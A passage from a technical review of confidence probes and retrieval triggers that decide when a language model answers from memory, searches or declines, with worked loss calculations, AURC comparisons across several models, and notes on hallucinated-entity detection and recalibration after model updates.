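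For example, a service might get 400 questions that the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly and 600 that it has a 30% chance of getting right. The expected loss is 40 + 420 = 460 if the service never searches, 250 if it always searches, and 40 + 150 = 190 if it searches only for the second group.

Declining to answer also carries a penalty. If it is 0.4, the system should never decline in this example, because the penalty for searching is lower. But a search for an obscure person may find little. If the model would still be wrong half the time after searching, the expected penalty for searching is 0.7, and the system should decline unless $p$ is above 0.6.

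None of this works if the scores are pulled towards the middle and left uncorrected. Suppose a faulty probe halves every distance from 0.5:

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,(p - 0.5)$$

An entity with a true probability of 0.9 gets a score of 0.70, so the system searches, which has a loss of 0.25, when answering would have had an expected loss of 0.10. Even a probability of 1.0 gives a score of only 0.75, so no entity passes the threshold and the system always searches. The loss in the example rises from 190 to 250.

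When the penalty for searching is high, the model makes the opposite mistake. If the penalty is 0.65, the threshold for answering from memory falls to 0.30. If the model's true chance of answering correctly about an entity is 0.2 but the score is 0.35, the model answers from memory with an 80% chance of being wrong.

However, a well-trained probe also keeps its scores near the average when the evidence is weak, so a narrow range doesn't prove that the scores need stretching. Stretching them in this case would make the probe overconfident. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the model's errors.

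The fixed 5% error rate after searching is also a simplification. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured the benefit of retrieval for each question as

$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{Q_{\text{with}} + \epsilon}{Q_{\text{without}} + \epsilon}$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the answer with or without retrieved passages and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average gain was positive on all three of their datasets. But on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, retrieval made the answer worse for more than 30% of questions.

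Statistics on the question's words and the document collection couldn't predict the gain from retrieval at all. A predictor that uses the model's internal state before it answers did much better, but not as well as methods that also use finished answers. Retrieving only when these methods predicted a benefit gave better answers than always retrieving.

### Measuring selective answering

In selective answering, a system answers a question only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk as well. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

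The area under this curve (AURC) sums up the ranking without committing to a threshold. Sort $n$ cases from most to least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

A lower AURC is better. If the two most confident of four answers are right and the other two are wrong, the risks at each step are 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.5, and the AURC is 0.21. The reverse order gives 0.79. A random order gives an average AURC equal to the overall error rate, which is 0.5 here, so an AURC is hard to interpret without the error rate.

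### The probe against methods that read the answer

Brzezinka compared his calibrated familiarity probe with two other measures available before generation and four methods that need generated answers. The best known of the four is semantic entropy. As Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, explain, one idea can be expressed in many ways, so the method measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. It samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes

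$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If three of five answers put a writer's birth in Gdańsk, one in Kraków and one in Łódź, the semantic entropy is 0.95. It is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ.

Brzezinka's version needs five sampled answers and a call to another model to group them, whereas the probe needs one pass over the question. The other three methods, called MIND, EigenTrack and D²HScore, read hidden states while the model writes one answer. These are the AURCs, with the result for a perfect ranking calculated from each error rate:

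| Model | Error rate | Perfect ranking | Probe | Concentration | Semantic entropy | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.841 | 0.55 | 0.701 | 0.719 | 0.697 | 0.712 to 0.785 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.600 | 0.23 | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.381 | 0.353 to 0.405 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.978 | 0.90 | 0.923 | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.964 to 0.986 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.922 | 0.72 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.841 to 0.972 |
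| Average | 0.835 | 0.60 | 0.797 | 0.81 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.773 |

Of the three methods that act before generation, the probe is best or tied for best on three of the four models, and on Qwen3 it is only 0.007 behind the concentration measure. The third method, the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, never beats the probe. The four methods that need an answer all do better than the probe on average, scoring 0.71 to 0.77 compared with 0.80 for the probe (lower is better).

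Almost all of that advantage comes from Gemma, the only model that refuses. Because the judge accepted most refusals as correct, the probe's AURC on Gemma is worse than that of a random order. When Brzezinka left out the refusals, every method scored between 0.83 and 0.93, close to the error rate of 0.90, so none of them helped much. Averaged over the other three models, the probe scored 0.825 with one pass over the question, about as well as semantic entropy, which scored 0.817 with five sampled answers. The remaining methods scored 0.86 to 0.90.

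The evidence for this is thin. Qwen3 was mostly right about only 7 entities and PLLuM about 25, so a few entities ranked well by chance can change these models' AURCs. Brzezinka also used AUROC to measure how well each method separates right from wrong answers, and the best method wasn't significantly better than the runner-up on any model. He adapted the other three detectors from their papers, leaving out MIND's original training procedure, so the comparison can't show how good the originals are.

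The error rates are also far higher than they would be in most services. They match a count that includes all 320 names and treats every answer about the 80 invented ones as an error. Part of the probe's success must therefore come from detecting invented names, which it was trained to do. A service whose users mostly ask about real and fairly well-known entities would benefit less from this.

Brzezinka writes that the probe outperforms a gate based only on popularity, measured by page views, for Bielik 11B. But he reports an AURC of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for popularity. Lower is better, so the popularity gate performed better unless he swapped the two figures.

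### Triggering a search from outside features

Page views have a practical advantage as a trigger, because a system can look them up without running the model. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, trained classifiers on 27 outside features, including page views, the number of facts in a database and the type of question. They tested them with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. These are some of the results for two of them, Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

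| Search when | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches per question | TriviaQA: accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.6% | 0 | 63.6% | 0 |
| Always | 49.6% | 1.00 | 61.0% | 1.00 |
| Page views suggest it | 49.8% | 0.92 | 63.2% | 0.15 |
| The model's draft is uncertain | 50.6% | 0.58 | 65.0% | 0.22 |
| It would really help | 60.8% | 0.55 | 73.6% | 0.36 |

Marina and colleagues conclude that outside features match methods based on the model's uncertainty while calling the model less often. The two approaches have similar accuracy, and a difference of one or two points on 500 questions could be chance. However, the page-view classifier searched for nearly every Natural Questions item, where searching helps on average, and for few TriviaQA items, where it hurts. It may have learned little beyond which choice suits each dataset. Both methods score about 9 to 11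 points below what perfect decisions would achieve, shown in the last row.

Min and colleagues instead count names in the training text, which is a more direct measure of what the model has read. After the first check on the question, their system examines each sentence the model writes. If the two entities in a claim never occur within the same 1,000 tokens of the training text, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. They tested it with OLMo 2 13B on 2WikiMultihopQA, which, like HotpotQA, requires several facts per answer. The system answered 41.7% of questions correctly, compared with 29.6% for a method triggered by the model's internal states and 28.9% for a single search at the start.

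This doesn't show that counts are a better trigger than hidden states, because the system also checks finished sentences and writes its search queries differently. The check can also miss false claims that link two entities which often occur together, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A name probe misses the same kind of error.

### Questions with no clear entity

Many questions contain no name worth scoring. Others name something different from what the model needs to recall. For example, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" names the club, but a score for the club doesn't predict whether the model will recall Oasis. A probe at the end of the prompt is a better choice for both kinds of question.

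Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a trigger of this kind for models that can use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one, then trained a logistic regression to predict this label from the hidden states of all layers at the last prompt token. Trained on 900 tasks, the regression had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on new tasks across six models. To act on the prediction, the system starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there.

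On average this removed 38% of tool calls and cost 1.7 points of accuracy. Asking the models to use tools sparingly removed a similar share but cost 8.4 points, because they also skipped tools they needed. Developers can adjust the balance with the probe's threshold. (The paper describes a lower threshold as skipping more calls, but under its own decision rule a lower threshold skips fewer.)

Only a third of the task types concern knowledge, and the hardest of those involve invented entities and events. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well the trigger would handle real but obscure people. In a test closer to ordinary use, on Search-o1, a benchmark for agents that search for information, the method cut searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

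Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, estimate what a model knows without training a probe. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and read the probability of "Yes" at several layers and tokens, without generating a reply. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 14B, this took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 152 seconds for semantic entropy, though the gap would be smaller for short factual answers. The method ranks questions only moderately well, with average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.67 in three models, and its average ECE is 0.13 to 0.17. Setting a threshold based on the consequences of each choice would still require labelled questions to recalibrate the score. Chen and colleagues also use the score to pass difficult questions to a larger model, another alternative to searching or declining.

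In *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025), the model drafts the first $k$ tokens of an answer without documents, and the system searches if the average entropy of the model's token probabilities is too high. The draft requires a few extra forward passes but shows how the model would begin its answer.

A single score also can't distinguish a missing fact from one with several competing versions. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) illustrate this with football coaches in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*. A model's training text may not include the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, so the model needs to search. For Chelsea, the text includes many coaches from different years, and the researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning could help the model pick the latest. They propose one probe for how often a fact occurs in the training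 text and another for how evenly its competing versions are spread. Their first results use semantic entropy and a related measure instead of these probes, so the idea is still untested. Reasoning also can't reveal changes that happened after training, so questions about current facts may need a search even when the score is high.

### Catching invented entities as the model writes

A score computed from the question can't cover names that first appear in the answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or invented. Each name, date or citation receives the highest score among its tokens.

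On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected invented entities with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version of the probe that also trains small additions to the model reached 0.90. When set to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities, this better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. If 20 of 100 entities in a text were invented, it would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag 8 supported ones. The labels are also imperfect. In a test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

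Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and decline to answer as soon as any token scored too high. On a set of short factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but the system lost about half of its correct answers when the threshold was strict enough to reduce invented content meaningfully. They consider this trade-off impractical for real use. The method is weakest at detecting false links between real entities.

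A probe trained on one open model could check text written by another when the first model read that text, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Mrykhin and Malykh found something similar for short answers, and the largest detector model was typically the best, whichever model had written them. Outsiders could therefore check a closed model's text this way, but only after it has been written.

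### Monitoring after an update

Any update to the model can break the calibration. For example, fine-tuning LLaMA 2 7B on one Wikipedia page roughly halved its accuracy on some other entities without lowering the scores that estimate its knowledge of them. Developers should test the updated model on a sample of questions before reusing an old threshold. If answers from memory were right 85% of the time before the update, 300 questions would be enough to measure the new rate to within about 4 percentage points.

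If the scores still rank entities well and only their level has shifted, refitting $a$ and $b$ is enough. If the ranking has got worse, the probe needs retraining. The same check is needed when users start asking about different things or when the search engine is replaced, since a new search engine changes the error rate after searching.

When the system searches, ordinary logs don't record whether the model would have answered correctly from memory, so developers can use them to detect overconfidence but not needless searching. To detect both, developers can have the model also answer a small random share of the searched questions from memory, without showing those answers to users.

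### Choosing topics for further training

Gottesman and Geva suggest using low scores to find gaps that further training could fill. Multiplying the expected error rate by the number of questions would set priorities better than the score alone. If users ask about a village 10 times a month and the model is right 10% of the time, it gives 9 wrong answers. If they ask about a novelist 500 times a month and it is right 60% of the time, it gives 200, so the novelist would come first despite the higher score.

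More text may not be the right remedy either. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that strong models have often stored obscure facts they can't recall. If so, letting the model reason before it answers may help more. Gottesman and Geva showed that scores rise after training on an entity, but they did not show that low scores identify the entities most worth training on. A test could train one copy of a model on entities chosen by score and another on the same number chosen by page views, then compare the two copies on the questions users ask.
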